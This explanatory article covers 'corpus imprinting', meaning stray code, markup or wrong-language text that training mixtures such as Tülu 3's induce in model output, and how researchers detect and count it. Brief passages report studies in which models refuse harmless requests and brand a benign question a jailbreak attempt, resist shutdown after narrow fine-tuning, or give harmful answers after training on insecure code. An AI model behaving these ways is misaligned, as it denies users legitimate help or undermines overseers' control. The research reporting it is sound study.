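# Corpus imprinting: how training data shows up as stray HTML, code and wrong-language text in language model output

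## What is corpus imprinting?

Corpus imprinting occurs when a surface form that training data made habitual for a language model, such as computer code, markup, a particular language or a stock phrase, appears in the model's answers to unrelated prompts. Murray, Qi and colleagues found in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) that Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), sometimes writes program code because a request uses formal vocabulary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written entirely in English. For *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Freeburg told twelve models to write essays in flowing prose with no formatting, and Claude Haiku 3.5 still used about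 one heading, bullet point or piece of bold text per thousand words.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the model produces a token that marks the end or the answer reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

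P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Because each token is drawn at random, a habit appears in only a fraction of answers. If the token that opens a block of code has a probability of 0.03 as the first token of an answer, about three in a hundred answers to the same prompt will open with code, and the rest will be ordinary prose. According to Murray and colleagues, Tülu 3 answers some simple questions with an unwanted piece of fiction in roughly 8% of attempts. A stray form tends to continue once it has begun because each token becomes part of the context for the next, and after the opening of a code block the most likely continuation is code. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At low temperature the most likely token is nearly always chosen, so rare habits mostly disappear from the output.

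### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of unstructured text. Modern collections contain trillions of tokens, mostly from the public internet (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025). The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and an executive order, a stray "search:" label and some calendar trivia about 2009. Web pages often run on like this, and pretraining only teaches a model to continue them. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 trained from a Llama 3.1 base, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms,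 then stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for much of that change. Developers train the model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers usually mask the prompt so that only errors on the response count. The model learns to predict each response from its prompt, and any feature of the prompt that tends to accompany a certain kind of response can help, whether or not anyone intended it to. A feature that the model has learned to use this way is called a cue; formal wording, for example, is a cue for Tülu 3.

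Preference tuning comes next in the usual recipe. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the better one. In one common version a separate reward model learns a score r for each response, such that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If judges tend to prefer neatly laid-out answers, a neat layout raises the score, as good content does. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a reward model like the one just described, or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

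Developers usually combine several datasets at each of these stages. The training mixture is the set of datasets and their proportions. Tülu 3's SFT mixture, for example, has about 940,000 examples, including one mathematics dataset that makes up 6.8% of the total and 220 prompts for teaching the model who developed it. Each dataset has its own purpose, and Murray and colleagues point out that developers may never audit the collection as a whole.

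A chat template is a set of fixed markers that show which text is the user's and which is the model's. The fine-tuning examples contain these markers, and the chat software adds them to every new message. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen open models short openings with no topic, such as "Let's think step by step." With a chat template, models often asked what the user would like to think through. Without one, they went straight to writing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced programming text 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen models frequently produced multiple-choice exam questions. These results suggest which kinds of text the models produce most readily when the template is missing, though the texts can hardly be called misplaced, since an opening with no topic rules nothing out.

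### Three conditions

An output is a case of corpus imprinting when all of the following hold:

1. The form was frequent in the training data, or the data tied it to a cue that the prompt contains.
2. Neither the prompt nor the task calls for the form.
3. The form recurs across different prompts.

A stray output is a response, or part of one, in a form that nothing called for, whatever its cause. It is a habit if it recurs, and an accident of sampling if it doesn't. A habit is an imprint only if it comes from the training data rather than another source, such as a hidden instruction from the company that runs the service.

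One quirk of Tülu 3 meets every condition. The model tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with the phrase "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues found this pairing in more than 100,000 of its training examples. Where a prompt had parts numbered 1 and 2, 93% of the responses included the phrase. When they trained models on the same problems with the phrase deleted, those models never used it. Retraining with part of the data removed or changed is called ablation, and it is the most direct way to establish that a habit comes from the data. Outsiders cannot do this for a model whose training data is secret, so for most commercial models they can only infer the link to the data.

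The hardest condition to apply in practice is whether a prompt calls for a form. Training examples show that a behaviour should occur, but seldom where it should stop. Murray and colleagues see this as the main difference between their subject and "shortcut learning", an older machine-learning term for a model's reliance on incidental features of its data. In the classic studies of shortcuts, the right feature is usually well defined, but there is no ground truth for whether the answer to a question about travel plans should include a few lines of Python.

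"Corpus imprinting" is not an established term, and researchers study its parts under several names. These include "shortcut learning", "spurious correlations" and "behavioural routing", which refers to the way features of a prompt select one behaviour over another. Murray and colleagues use "chunky post-training", where the chunks are the separate datasets in a mixture. Their category is wider than corpus imprinting because it includes errors unrelated to surface form, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 answering "Is 5+8=13?" by saying the sum is incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses "language confusion" for output in the wrong language, whether a whole response, a line or a single word. Kwon and Zou write about a model's "top-of-mind" behaviour, and Freeburg describes Markdown "leaking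 into prose". *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) uses "imprint" differently, to mean the training text that a model already knows, and presents a way to identify that text.

### Neighbouring phenomena

The phenomenon closest to corpus imprinting is verbatim memorisation. A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the wording at a length unlikely to occur by chance. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial-scale models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, with unbroken runs of more than 460 words, although the prompts contained only descriptions of the plot. Before this fine-tuning, GPT-4o had produced no run longer than 26 words. Corpus imprinting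 differs because the model reproduces a form with new content each time, rather than the content of one particular source. For example, the code that Tülu 3 writes for a formally worded request need not match any program in its training data.

Stock phrases and boilerplate complicate this distinction because they are both verbatim and habitual. Research on memorisation tends to exclude them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) recomputes its scores without code and boilerplate, and again using only passages whose first 50 tokens occur fewer than ten times in the training data, so that common forms and duplicated text are not mistaken for memorisation. Much of the text these filters remove is the kind that causes corpus imprinting.

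Code-switching is the deliberate and appropriate alternation between languages that many bilingual people practise every day. Marchisio and colleagues reserve "language confusion" for errors, and treat a Japanese writer's use of the English acronym "AI" as natural. The same words can be code-switching in one text and language confusion in another, depending on whether a competent writer of the language would have used them there.

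A related phenomenon is narrow training that changes a model's apparent views or persona. The security blog post *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper on what its researchers call "weird generalization". They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. When asked about other things, the model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Here too, a narrow set of examples has effects far outside its subject, but the effect is on what the model asserts. A rough way to distinguish this from corpus imprinting is to check whether changing the answer's language or formatting would fix it. A misplaced Russian reply may be perfectly good once translated into English, as may an essay once its asterisks are deleted, but reformatting can't correct the claim about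 the telegraph. The test works less well for code, since a program is sometimes the whole answer.

Some apparent cases are only display faults. Markdown is a plain-text notation in which, for instance, a pair of asterisks on each side of a word makes it bold. Its creator, John Gruber, published it in 2004 as "a text-to-HTML conversion tool for web writers", HTML being the markup language of web pages. If a chat window or an email program skips the conversion, the reader sees asterisks and hash signs in an answer that is correctly formatted. Opening the raw output in a viewer that renders Markdown shows whether this has happened. A display fault can't excuse the markup in the essays by Claude Haiku 3.5, because the instruction had ruled out markup of any kind.

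### Two borderline cases

A Chinese technical term in a Korean answer can be ordinary usage or language confusion. Much of Korean's technical vocabulary comes from Chinese roots, and Korean writers occasionally put Chinese characters in brackets after a word to show which of several homonyms they mean. A Chinese term used this way is as ordinary as "AI" in Japanese text. But a term in the simplified characters of mainland China, used where Korean has its own common word, is language confusion at the level of a single word. It is also easy to miss, since the word-level check that Marchisio and colleagues use for Korean searches only for English words. Even then, one such slip is just a stray output. To call it imprinting, we would need to see the same kind of insertion on other prompts and have some reason to think that Chinese text in the training data caused it.

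It is harder to say whether a bulleted list that nobody requested is stray, because some tasks need a list more than others. Lambert gives the example of a user who asks how to sleep better and receives headings, numbered steps and bullets. That list is not stray, because the advice consists of separate items that are easier to follow in a list, and developers now encourage this style on purpose. Essays, however, usually run in paragraphs. In response to plain requests for a 1,000-word essay, Freeburg counted 6.27 Markdown features per thousand words from GPT-4.1, and none from GPT-5.4 or Llama 3.3 70B. The task therefore doesn't require Markdown, and it seems fair to call bullets in these essays mildly stray. They are clearly stray if the user explicitly asked for prose only.

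The frequency of lists in pretraining text may not be enough to explain why models write lists that users didn't request. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, tested five small base models and found that they add no more markup than human authors do. When given prose with every announcement of structure removed, the models did not add one back. If larger base models behave the same way, unrequested lists come more from fine-tuning and preference tuning, where example answers and judges' preferences determine the layout.

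## How does a mixture of datasets produce habits on unrelated prompts?

Murray and colleagues attribute such habits to how developers assemble the data used after pretraining. Under their "chunky post-training" hypothesis, each dataset in a mixture is meant to teach a behaviour but also has incidental features, such as a typical vocabulary, layout or answer length. Because these features differ between datasets, the model learns to use them as cues for how to respond. An ordinary prompt that shares such a feature can then trigger the kind of response that accompanied it in training.

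Ai2's procedure for Tülu 3 shows how a mixture becomes chunky. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the model's technical report, the developers first built a separate data mixture for each skill and kept whichever scored best on that skill, ignoring every other evaluation. They then combined these mixtures, and added or dropped datasets where a skill lagged. The final SFT mixture includes 149,960 prompts from one synthetic maths dataset, 107,276 from a coding dataset called Evol CodeAlpaca and 100,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o wrote the solutions to the synthetic maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs for the synthetic Python questions, and expert workers wrote a general dataset called No Robots. So when the subject changes in this mixture, the author and style of the responses often change too.

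A model can learn to associate a style with almost any feature of a prompt, such as its language. Tülu 3 lists all eight planets and adds a remark about Pluto when asked in English how many planets are in the solar system. It gives only the number, in one short sentence, when the question is in Malay.

### A simplified model of the mixture

A simple formula illustrates the effect of a cue, although a real network contains no such calculation. Suppose that a model first estimated which dataset a prompt came from, and then answered in the manner of that dataset. The probability of answer y to prompt x would be

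P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) × Pₖ(y | x),

where Pₖ(y | x) is the probability of y in the manner of dataset k, and P(k | x) is the weight of dataset k for this prompt. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to the dataset's share of the mixture, wₖ, times the probability of finding the prompt in that dataset:

P(k | x) ∝ wₖ × Pₖ(x).

The idea of a hidden variable behind each text is older than the chunky hypothesis. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) models each pretraining document as the product of a hidden concept, which the language model infers from its prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses a sum like the one above, but over pairs of a "key" and a task, where a key is a word or structural pattern that points to the task. It presents the sum as a conceptual abstraction, and the sum over datasets is also only a conceptual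 abstraction.

Suppose a coding dataset makes up 10% of a mixture of 940,000 examples, and a certain word occurs in 2,000 examples, 1,700 of them in the coding dataset. These counts are similar to those in Tülu 3's data for "elucidate", one of the formal words that act as cues for code.

| | Coding dataset | All other data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 94,000 | 846,000 |
| Examples with the word | 1,700 | 300 |
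| Chance that an example has the word | 1.81% | 0.035% |

The word is about 51 times as common in the coding dataset as elsewhere. Without the word, the odds that a prompt belongs to the coding dataset are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 51 gives odds of 51 to 9, so the word raises the weight of the coding dataset from 10% to 85%. The counts give the same figure, since 1,700 of the word's 2,000 uses are in the coding dataset. The weight would still be 85% if the coding dataset were half the size but still had 1,700 uses of the word.

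Real prompts contain many words, and most of them may be more common outside the coding dataset. Suppose the rest of a request about travel plans is 100 times as common outside the coding dataset as inside it. The coding dataset would then have a weight of about 0.1% without the formal word and about 5% with it. These figures treat the word as independent of the rest of the prompt, which is rarely true. If every response in the coding dataset contains code, the word raises the share of answers with this habit from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. A cue can therefore produce a noticeable habit even when it is far too weak to decide the form of most answers.

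### How one stray token becomes a stray answer

The same calculation applies after each token, because the tokens already written are part of the evidence. For the travel request, the coding dataset has a weight of about 5%. If half of the responses in that dataset open with the marker for a block of code, and only 1 in 200 responses elsewhere do, about 3% of answers to the request would open with the marker. In those answers, the coding dataset's weight would rise from 5% to about 85% after a single token. Another token that is 20 times as common in the coding dataset would raise it above 99%. Code would then be the likely continuation, so the model could write the rest of the program without producing another unlikely token.

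*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gives a general theory of such sudden changes. It shows that they arise when generation narrows to one sub-population of the distribution a model has learned. It also reports that these "critical windows" often coincide with failures on maths and reasoning benchmarks. In corpus imprinting, the sub-population could be the contents of one dataset.

A single misplaced word can instead come from the small probability that a language model gives to every word. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) treats a model as a blend of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform distribution over all words. Training encourages this blend because a model is penalized heavily for giving almost no probability to a word that then occurs. The paper's example is a simple model that predicts each word from the previous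 four. Once it draws a word that never followed those four in its training data, it can only draw from the uniform part, and it produces nonsense. The two mechanisms should be distinguishable, because a start that resembles a well-represented dataset should lead to fluent code or fluent Russian, whereas a draw from the uniform part should produce a word that doesn't fit the text around it.

Any one draw of the second kind is extremely unlikely, but a long answer offers many chances. If each token has a probability ε of being stray, the probability of at least one stray token among n is

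1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.00001, this is about 1% when n = 1,000 and 9.5% when n = 10,000. The probability of each individual token can be much smaller than ε. For example, 10,000 tokens in the wrong script, each with a probability of one in a billion, have a total probability of 0.00001. Hewitt and colleagues describe a sampling method that rejects every token below a fixed threshold. With their example threshold of 0.0003, it would block all of these tokens but not the code marker in the travel example, which has a probability of 3%.

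The formula assumes the same risk at every position, which is unrealistic but barely changes the result when the risks are small. Ten positions with a risk of 0.001 each and 990 with no risk also give about 1%. The effect of a first error on later ones is less certain. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models long tasks along with the knowledge and plan they needed. The models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context, though reasoning before answering reduced the problem. These were errors in carrying out a task, not stray words or markup. If stray tokens behave similarly, the formula may estimate fairly well how many answers contain at least one, but it will underestimate how many stray tokens those answers contain.

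### The "I hope it is correct" experiment

The most direct test of the chunky hypothesis concerns the phrase that ends many of Tülu 3's maths solutions. The phrase got into the data because the prompt Ai2 gave GPT-4o for writing solutions, reproduced in *Tulu 3*, asked for it. The phrase doesn't affect whether a solution is right, so Murray and colleagues could study it without also changing the model's ability at maths.

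The cue is a two-part problem with labels such as "1." and "2." or "Role A" and "Role B", and the phrase follows it in more than 100,000 training examples. Murray and colleagues trained a grid of models, separately varying the number of two-part problems with their original responses and the number with only the phrase removed from the responses. They then measured how often each model used the phrase on new two-part problems.

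The model never used the phrase when no training examples contained it. It used the phrase more often as the number of examples with it rose, and less often as the number without it rose. Murray and colleagues conclude that the model learns a probability of using the phrase, as the mixture formula would lead us to expect. If *a* training responses to a certain kind of prompt contain the phrase and *b* do not, a model that matched its data would use the phrase in a fraction *a* / (*a* + *b*) of its answers to such prompts. With 30,000 examples that contain the phrase and 10,000 that don't, that would be 75%.

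SFT caused this habit, because the models in the grid differed only in their SFT data and only some of them used the phrase. Llama 3.1 may well have encountered the phrase during pretraining, which may have made it easier to learn, but pretraining alone did not produce the habit. The maths problems alone did not produce it either, since models trained on the same problems without the phrase did not add it. The test prompts were also two-part maths problems, so the experiment shows how a cue becomes tied to a phrase but gives little evidence of how far the phrase might spread to other subjects. It also leaves open how a full course of RL would have affected the rates.

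### A habit from 220 examples

The small dataset that teaches Tülu 3 who made it is a better example of a habit spreading beyond the training prompts. Ai2's staff wrote answers to 24 prompts and repeated them to make 240 examples. Filtering reduced the datasets slightly, and Murray and colleagues count 220 such prompts in the final data, or about 0.02% of the mixture. From these, Tülu 3 learned to name Ai2 as its maker, but it sometimes says Ai2 made other companies' models too. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain this error, since Murray and colleagues point out that Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023 and Llama 3.1's knowledge runs to December 2023.

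The result is more a false statement than a misplaced form, but the formula may explain why so few examples can have this effect. A dataset's weight depends on what share of the prompts resembling x it contains, and a tiny dataset can contain nearly all of them. Ai2 had filtered the other datasets for keywords such as "OpenAI" and removed existing responses with information about models or their developers. Probably few of the remaining questions about who made a language model had an answer other than Ai2. The filter was presumably meant to stop Tülu 3 from claiming to be someone else's model, but it may also have removed examples that would have shown when the "made by Ai2" answer doesn't apply.

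### Where the mixture picture fails

Every training example adjusts the same parameters in a neural network, whichever dataset it comes from, so training on one dataset can change answers to prompts that resemble those in another. For example, Murray and colleagues found that removing a general dataset of pushback against users made models less likely to reject true statements about inventions.

Some of this spillover happens without a cue in the prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured how fine-tuning on a single subject changed models' activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it reads, over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. It then added the average change, scaled up, to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained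 on false facts about baking began a cake recipe. The model would not ordinarily answer this way, but the experiment reveals a trace of baking on text where the formula would give the baking data almost no weight. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, so it is probably much weaker in a broad mixture like Tülu 3's.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test of the formula in *Conditional misalignment*, where they controlled the proportions of the mixture. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure program code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. When trained on the insecure code alone, these models give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In mixtures with up to 90% insecure code, such answers to plain questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With an added instruction to format answers as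 a Python string, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% at only 20% insecure code. These results are consistent with a cue that selects a dataset. On some individual questions, however, harmful answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then became rarer as the share grew. Dubiński and colleagues trained additional models to rule out chance, and describe the interaction as "more complex than simple dilution". The formula cannot produce such a peak from two datasets that each have a fixed manner of answering, because it always gives a larger share a larger weight, whatever the prompt.

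Cues can also be more general than individual words. For *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad security, legal or medical advice, with some safe examples mixed in. The models answered most general questions acceptably, but when a single sentence placed the user in the training domain, such as a medical situation, they gave bad answers at rates of 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. The formula can account for this, since such sentences had appeared only with bad advice. Mai and Kaczér then replaced half of the safe examples with copies of the other half, adding situation sentences from the fine-tuning data to the copies. The rates fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Using sentences from everyday conversations instead achieved about three quarters of the improvement. These should have helped very little if the models had simply linked medical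 wording to bad advice, so part of the cue seems to have been the prompt's structure, a description of the user's situation followed by a request.

One way to fix the formula is to let k stand for a persona, one of the voices a model can adopt, instead of a dataset. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) write the sum this way in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They argue that fine-tuning raises the weight of one persona for every prompt, including prompts far from the subject of the data. In one experiment, training on financial advice from Reddit with a right-wing skew moved a model's answers to the right on unrelated political topics. A persona explains this shift better than a dataset label does, but this explanation is much harder to test. Developers can count the examples in a dataset, but they have no comparable way to measure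 a persona's share.

Removing the training examples that show a habit does not always remove the habit. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* describes a version of Gemini 3 Flash trained on 10,000 prompts with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model tended to doubt that the year was 2026. For 734 of the prompts, either Gemini 3.1 Pro's response or the one in the original dataset mentioned a date. Using the original responses for those prompts eliminated the doubt, but leaving the prompts out had almost no effect. The team thinks related behaviour "leaks in" from the remaining examples. An exact phrase such as "I hope it is correct" is easier to remove, because the rest of the data contains no milder version that could bring it back.

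Reading the data is also an unreliable way to foresee such effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that produced 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but change a model's behaviour outside their subject, for instance by making it resist being shut down. Ye and colleagues showed 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers, who in 63% of trials correctly predicted a behaviour that the data induced, against 50% for guessing. A frontier language model scored 86%, so the examples contain usable evidence that people evidently don't notice. Competing explanations for the effects include a change of persona and the geometry of the network's internal representations. The search favoured datasets with unexpected effects, and models were fine-tuned on each dataset separately, so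 the count can't be used to estimate how common these effects are in a mixture of Tülu 3's size.

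## How are stray outputs found and counted?

To count stray outputs, researchers have to determine the language or format of each response and whether the prompt called for it. Software can easily check the language or format of millions of responses, but fixed rules can't determine what the user wanted. Researchers who rely on rules therefore choose prompts whose correct language or format is already known, and count anything else as an error.

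### Checks for the wrong language

The best-known test for wrong-language output is the Language Confusion Benchmark by Marchisio and colleagues. It has 2,600 prompts that should be answered in the language they are written in, and 4,500 English prompts with instructions to answer in another language. A program splits each response into lines and uses fastText, a small text classifier, to identify each line's language. It skips lines of four words or fewer because such classifiers are unreliable on short text.

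Off-the-shelf tools can't identify the language of single words, so the benchmark uses two simpler checks. In languages with their own script, such as Arabic or Korean, it looks for English words from a dictionary list. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from other scripts, which it identifies by their Unicode numbers, since Unicode groups most characters by script. This catches a Chinese character in a French sentence, but none of the benchmark's checks catch "Hope this helps!" at the end of a Spanish answer, because the line is too short for fastText and all its letters are Latin.

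Names and technical terms cause false positives. Marchisio and colleagues removed capitalised words from their dictionary, and dropped prompts about subjects such as American national parks, where a good answer may contain English names. The detector in *TLPO* (2026), which describes a training method against language confusion, flags any word with a character from outside the target language, but exempts units of measurement, function names, web addresses, capitalised words and emojis. A manual inspection of 10,937 flagged cases found only nine false alarms, mostly rare emojis. *TLPO* also says the detector misses practically no errors, because a character's script is never in doubt. That seems too optimistic, since the exemption for capitalised words lets some stray English through, and a Chinese word in a Japanese answer may consist entirely of characters that Japanese also uses.

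A general-purpose tool that identifies the language of each word would avoid some of these gaps, but its errors add up quickly. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) combines several such tools and averages 93.3% accuracy per word. At that rate, about seven words would be mislabeled in a 100-word answer with no stray text. If the errors were independent, 99.9% of such answers would have at least one, so a test that rejects an answer for one word labeled as the wrong language would reject nearly all of them.

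Legitimate code also complicates counting, because most programming languages use English keywords. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats code and mathematical expressions as belonging to no language and ignores them when finding switches between Chinese and English. Marchisio and colleagues instead left out prompts that ask for code, equations or data formats such as HTML, because language identification works poorly on non-standard text. They also left out multiple-choice questions, requests for lists and questions with one-word answers. The benchmark's scores therefore apply to ordinary prose. If a model answered one of the remaining Turkish prompts with unrequested Python, fastText would probably label the code as English or some other language, and the response would count as language confusion.

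Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, did not use this benchmark because they found that its detector made errors and that some of its prompts called for answers in more than one language. Instead, they had models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters. They counted any Latin letter in a model's translation as an error. The reference translations are a good way to establish whether Latin letters are needed, but this method penalises a model that reasonably keeps a brand name in Latin letters where the reference transliterates it. It also can't distinguish between languages that share a script, such as Spanish and English.

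### From errors to pass rates

Marchisio and colleagues count a response as correct only if it contains no errors at all, since a single foreign word can make an answer jarring or hard to follow. They report three figures:

- Line-level pass rate (LPR) = responses with no line errors / all responses
- Word-level pass rate (WPR) = responses with neither line errors nor word errors / responses with no line errors
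- Language confusion pass rate (LCPR) = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

WPR leaves out responses with line errors because an English line in an Arabic answer would otherwise also count as a string of word errors. If 20 of 100 responses have line errors and 4 of the other 80 have word errors, LPR is 80/100 = 0.80, WPR is 76/80 = 0.95, and LCPR, their harmonic mean, is about 0.87. The share of responses with no detected error is LPR times WPR, or 0.76, which is lower than LCPR.

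The harmonic mean is useful when one rate is very low. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and the last one entirely in Arabic, its LPR is 1% but its WPR is 100%. The ordinary average of the two would be about 50%, while their harmonic mean, LCPR, is about 2%.

Longer responses have more chances to fail, even under Marchisio and colleagues' cap of 100 tokens, so terse models have an advantage. Models whose tokens are shorter pieces of text also have an advantage, because their 100 tokens contain fewer words.

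The same name can also refer to different measures. In *TLPO*, "word pass rate" is the share of words that pass, not the share of responses. Before any corrective training, Llama 3.1 8B had a word pass rate of 99.9%, while 96.0% of its responses were free of errors. Those figures do not count English as an error. When *TLPO* did count it, the average share of error-free responses across four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, was 63.3%. Much of that English was probably the ordinary use of English terms, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an error.

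Some studies use more lenient measures. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) averages the share of each response that is in the wrong language, so one stray word in a long answer barely affects the result. *OLA* (2026), which studies prompts that mix two languages, passes a response if most of its sentences are in the expected language. This test works for finding whole answers in the wrong language, but it would miss nearly all single-word errors. A model may also introduce a text in one language with a remark in another, such as "Here is the revised draft:", so *OLA* uses GPT-4o to separate such remarks from the text in tasks where they could affect the result.

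### Checks for markup and code

Markup is easier to recognise than language because most of it has a fixed syntax. A block of code in Markdown normally opens and closes with a line of three backticks, known as a code fence. A heading starts with one or more hash signs, and an HTML element usually has an opening and a closing tag in angle brackets. A short pattern can find each of these. An HTML parser can also check whether the tags form a valid structure, which helps to separate real markup from ordinary text that contains "less than" and "greater than" signs.

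Even a perfect parser can't determine whether markup belongs in an output. An explanation of how to make text bold on a web page should contain HTML tags, and a request for a Python function should produce a code fence. As with wrong-language text, the researcher has to either choose prompts that don't call for markup or explicitly tell the model not to use it, as Freeburg did by asking for essays with no formatting.

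Patterns also miss structure that lacks the expected symbols, such as code without a fence. For a survey of training corpora, Freeburg counted headings, list markers, horizontal rules and block quotes, and tracked code fences and tables separately because they mark content rather than the arrangement of a document. A second detector searched for headings without Markdown, which it identified as short lines between blank lines that don't end as prose does. It found only 4 of the 141 chapter headings in *Moby-Dick*, because headings such as "CHAPTER 1. Loomings." end in a full stop, as sentences do. A similar check on model output would presumably miss many plain-text headings.

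### Searching for failures with SURF

Rules work well when researchers already know which prompts to try. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find such prompts automatically. The user writes a rubric that describes the failure to look for and when the behaviour would be appropriate. SURF only needs to send prompts and read the responses, so it also works on commercial models whose data and parameters are secret.

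The search goes as follows:

1. It starts with a pool of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues had a language model extract these from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data.
2. It draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test answers each prompt, and another language model, the judge, scores the response against the rubric from 0 to 100. A score above 70 is meant to indicate a failure that users would clearly find unwarranted.
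4. The highest-scoring prompts go into a buffer, along with their responses, scores and attributes.
5. Each attribute gets a new weight, and the next round draws attributes according to these weights. The search runs for up to about 20 rounds.

An attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of all buffered prompts that have it. Suppose the buffer holds three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 30. If the first two have formal wording and the last two mention travel, formal wording gets a weight of 170 and travel gets 110. With no other attributes in the pool, a draw would pick formal wording 61% of the time. Over several rounds, the search concentrates on combinations that tend to produce the failure. Separate runs settle on different combinations, so Murray and colleagues usually run 15 in parallel.

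The judge's instructions also favor realistic prompts, which makes the search less likely to fill up with nonsense. On a rubric for wrongly contradicting the user, a reply that called a question about a Chinese veterans' law a "fabricated jailbreak attempt" scored 91, while a milder reply that questioned the user's source material scored 31.

Murray and colleagues report the percentage of each search's 75 final outputs that violated the rubric. These percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. Claude Haiku 4.5's figure of 100% for refusing harmless requests means that all 75 final outputs were such refusals, not that the model refuses every harmless request. Each search used 108,000 prompts (15 runs of 20 rounds, with 360 prompts per round). Even if only one prompt in a thousand caused a failure, random sampling would find about 108 failures, more than the 75 needed for a figure of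 100%.

A low figure is just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 has 0% for unnecessary code, yet the same paper includes an example of it turning a few sentences about what to do in different weather into a program. All the models had low figures for misplaced mathematics, but Murray and colleagues say the search may have been less effective for that category.

A prompt can also enter the buffer because of one unlucky response. To check for this, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 responses to every version, for a total of 90,000 responses per search. Outside mathematics, the failures generally recurred in tens of percent of responses, and rewording reduced the rate only slightly, so most of the failures were not accidents of sampling.

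An average over many prompts can hide large differences between similar prompts. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly rejected the sum in all 20 responses to "Is 2+5=7?" but in none of the 20 responses to "2+5=7?". The failures also became much rarer and harder to reproduce when Murray and colleagues added system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps therefore probably see fewer of these failures than the main results suggest.

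SURF is therefore better at showing that a habit exists than at measuring how often users encounter it. To measure frequency, researchers would need to judge responses to a random sample of real requests. The search also depends on its starting pool, so it may have trouble finding a habit whose cue is unlike anything in Tülu 3's prompts.

### Sampling without a topic

In a February 2026 study, Kwon and Zou sampled text from models with almost no prompt. They used 36 neutral openings in six styles, including "Actually," "This article presents," and bare punctuation. They drew 16,000 samples from each of 16 models, 256,000 in total, with no chat template and a limit of 4,096 tokens per sample. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled the subject of each text.

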